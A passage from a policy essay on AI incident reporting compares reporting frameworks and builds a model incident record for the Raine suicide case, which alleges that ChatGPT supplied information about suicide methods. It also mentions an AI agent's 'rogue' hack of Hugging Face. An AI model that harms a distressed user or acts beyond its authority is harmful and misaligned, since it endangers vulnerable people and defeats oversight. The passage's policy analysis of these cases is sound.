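The OECD framework from Perset and colleagues has 29 criteria for describing an incident, selected as the most useful of 88 candidates, including the harm, the people affected and the system's role. Countries can use the same form and still decide how to respond to each incident. Two countries that both record whether a victim was a child, for example, could combine their figures. But the framework is voluntary, and an entry about one death doesn't show how many people used the product safely.

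Other reporting forms emphasize different information. Sidhu and colleagues compared the OECD's form with the European Commission's draft, which starts with simple questions such as "What went wrong with the system?" and leaves the full analysis for a later report. A proposal from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also includes questions about whether the harm can be remedied and how often it occurs, and covers near misses. The Commission's approach is more realistic in the first days after a death, when nobody has read the whole chat log, while the Georgetown questions are more useful after someone has read it.

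Sidhu and colleagues recommend marking every entry as known, estimated or unknown, and linking the first report to later ones with a shared number. These small changes would prevent a good deal of confusion, such as an allegation from a lawsuit being recorded as fact when one database copies another.

Wei and Heim start by asking what a reporting system is for. A system meant to help developers learn from mistakes should protect the people who report them, while one meant to punish negligence needs names and evidence. One form can't serve both purposes well, which is a good reason to keep confidential reports of near misses separate from compulsory reports of deaths. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes criteria for deciding when a national incident needs an international response. Such criteria matter more for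 a model that attacks computers in several countries than for a single death linked to a chatbot.

### A model record

The record below applies these methods to the Raine case. It leaves out the method of death and the messages themselves, in line with safe-messaging guidelines.

| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A 16-year-old in California died by suicide in April 2025 | Known |
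| System | ChatGPT, using GPT-4o | Stated in the complaint |
| Exposure | Months of conversations, with more than 200 mentions of suicide | Alleged; total hours unpublished |
| System's behaviour | The family alleges that it gave information about methods. OpenAI says that it directed him to help more than 100 times | Disputed in part |
| Evidence | The complaint, OpenAI's answer and the full transcript | Transcript under seal; no independent review published |
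| Causality grade | Possible | Provisional |
| Alternative explanations | Risk factors for suicide that predated his use of ChatGPT | Stated by OpenAI |
| Denominator | About 500 million weekly users of all ages | Estimated |
| Missing denominator | American teenagers who discussed suicide with ChatGPT | Unpublished |
| Base rate | About 44,500 suicides a year among 500 million people at the world average | Estimated |
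| Fix | Parental controls and a model update in autumn 2025; GPT-4o removed from ChatGPT in February 2026 | Known |
| Evidence on the fix | OpenAI reported 65 percent fewer replies that fell short of its standards. Outsiders found later models safer in long simulated conversations | Partly independent |
| Next retest | 31 March 2027, and after each change of default model | Proposed |

The grade is "possible" because the timing fits and OpenAI has offered another explanation. An independent clinician with access to the transcript might change the grade. The case that ChatGPT contributed would be stronger if the transcript showed that the boy's state repeatedly worsened after particular replies, and weaker if it showed a steady decline that began before he confided in ChatGPT.

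The missing denominator is the number of users who discuss suicide, which matters more than the 500 million because most users never do. Mengesha and colleagues suggest writing questions about risk in a fixed form that names the people at risk, what exposes them, the harm and the period. Here the question would be how many American users aged 13 to 17 who discuss suicide with ChatGPT attempt suicide or die by suicide each year. OpenAI could estimate the number of these users from its own records, but estimating how many attempt or die by suicide would also require health records.

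The retest should check for the failure the family described. An outside laboratory could simulate long conversations between the current model and a distressed teenager who sometimes avoids explicit words, and publish how often the model misses the danger, gives harmful information or discourages contact with parents. The laboratory should use the same method each time.

### Privacy, lawsuits and trade secrets

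Adam Raine's parents chose to speak publicly, but many families won't want a public record of a relative's death. Removing the name may not be enough, since an age, a town and a month can identify someone. The public version of an incident report could give only an age group, a country and a year, while the regulator keeps the rest. Relatives should be able to correct that version before publication. The chat log needs even more protection, because it may contain secrets about living friends and parents.

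Companies reasonably fear that a report will become evidence against them. OpenAI itself revealed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, and by November California's attorney general had filed a lawsuit that blamed the company's lack of safeguards, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). The victim could have gone public anyway, so silence might not have protected OpenAI, but other companies' lawyers will have noticed that a lawsuit followed the disclosure.

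American law bars people who sue over a plane crash from using the official investigators' report as evidence, but lets them use the underlying facts. A similar rule for AI would keep an incident report out of court but let the family of someone who died obtain the chat logs and sue over the death. Immunity for the harm itself would go too far, because it would reward a company for reporting a death it could have prevented.

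Trade secrecy is a weaker objection to this kind of record. The model record contains no information about how OpenAI trained ChatGPT. The number of distressed teenagers among its users might embarrass the company, but competitors couldn't use it to build a better model. Kolt and colleagues suggest giving commercially sensitive details of a model's development only to governments and sharing information about risks, harms and safeguards more widely. Only developers that contribute would receive other developers' information, which would give reluctant companies a reason to take part.

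### Too many reports and too few readers

If developers had to report every incident, serious cases would be hard to find among the rest. OpenAI estimated that 1.2 million users showed signs of suicidal planning in a week. If it reported each of them, and an official spent half an hour on each report, the state would need 15,000 full-time officials for that company alone. Developers should report deaths and hospitalisations individually. For less serious events, it would be enough to provide a quarterly count with a denominator and a small random sample of cases that officials can read in full.

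Automated detection can reduce the work, but it shouldn't replace reports from people. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents. A family can notice that someone has stopped sleeping or now trusts only a chatbot, even if no single message would trigger an alert.

The industry could also shape the rules to suit itself. OpenAI's request for a stronger law may be sincere, but a large company can afford the cost of paperwork that might ruin a small competitor. Under SB 53, the developer also decides first whether an incident is serious enough to report. Officials can't tell whether it applied the definition honestly if they never see the incidents it decided not to report.

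Inspectors could check this by reading a random sample of the cases a developer decided not to report. Illinois's independent audits could include such a check, but auditors would have some reason to be lenient if developers chose and paid them. It would be safer if the regulator chose the sample and the auditor, and charged developers according to their revenue. The body that collects confidential reports should also be separate from the one that imposes fines, as in aviation, where NASA collects the reports and the regulator imposes the fines.
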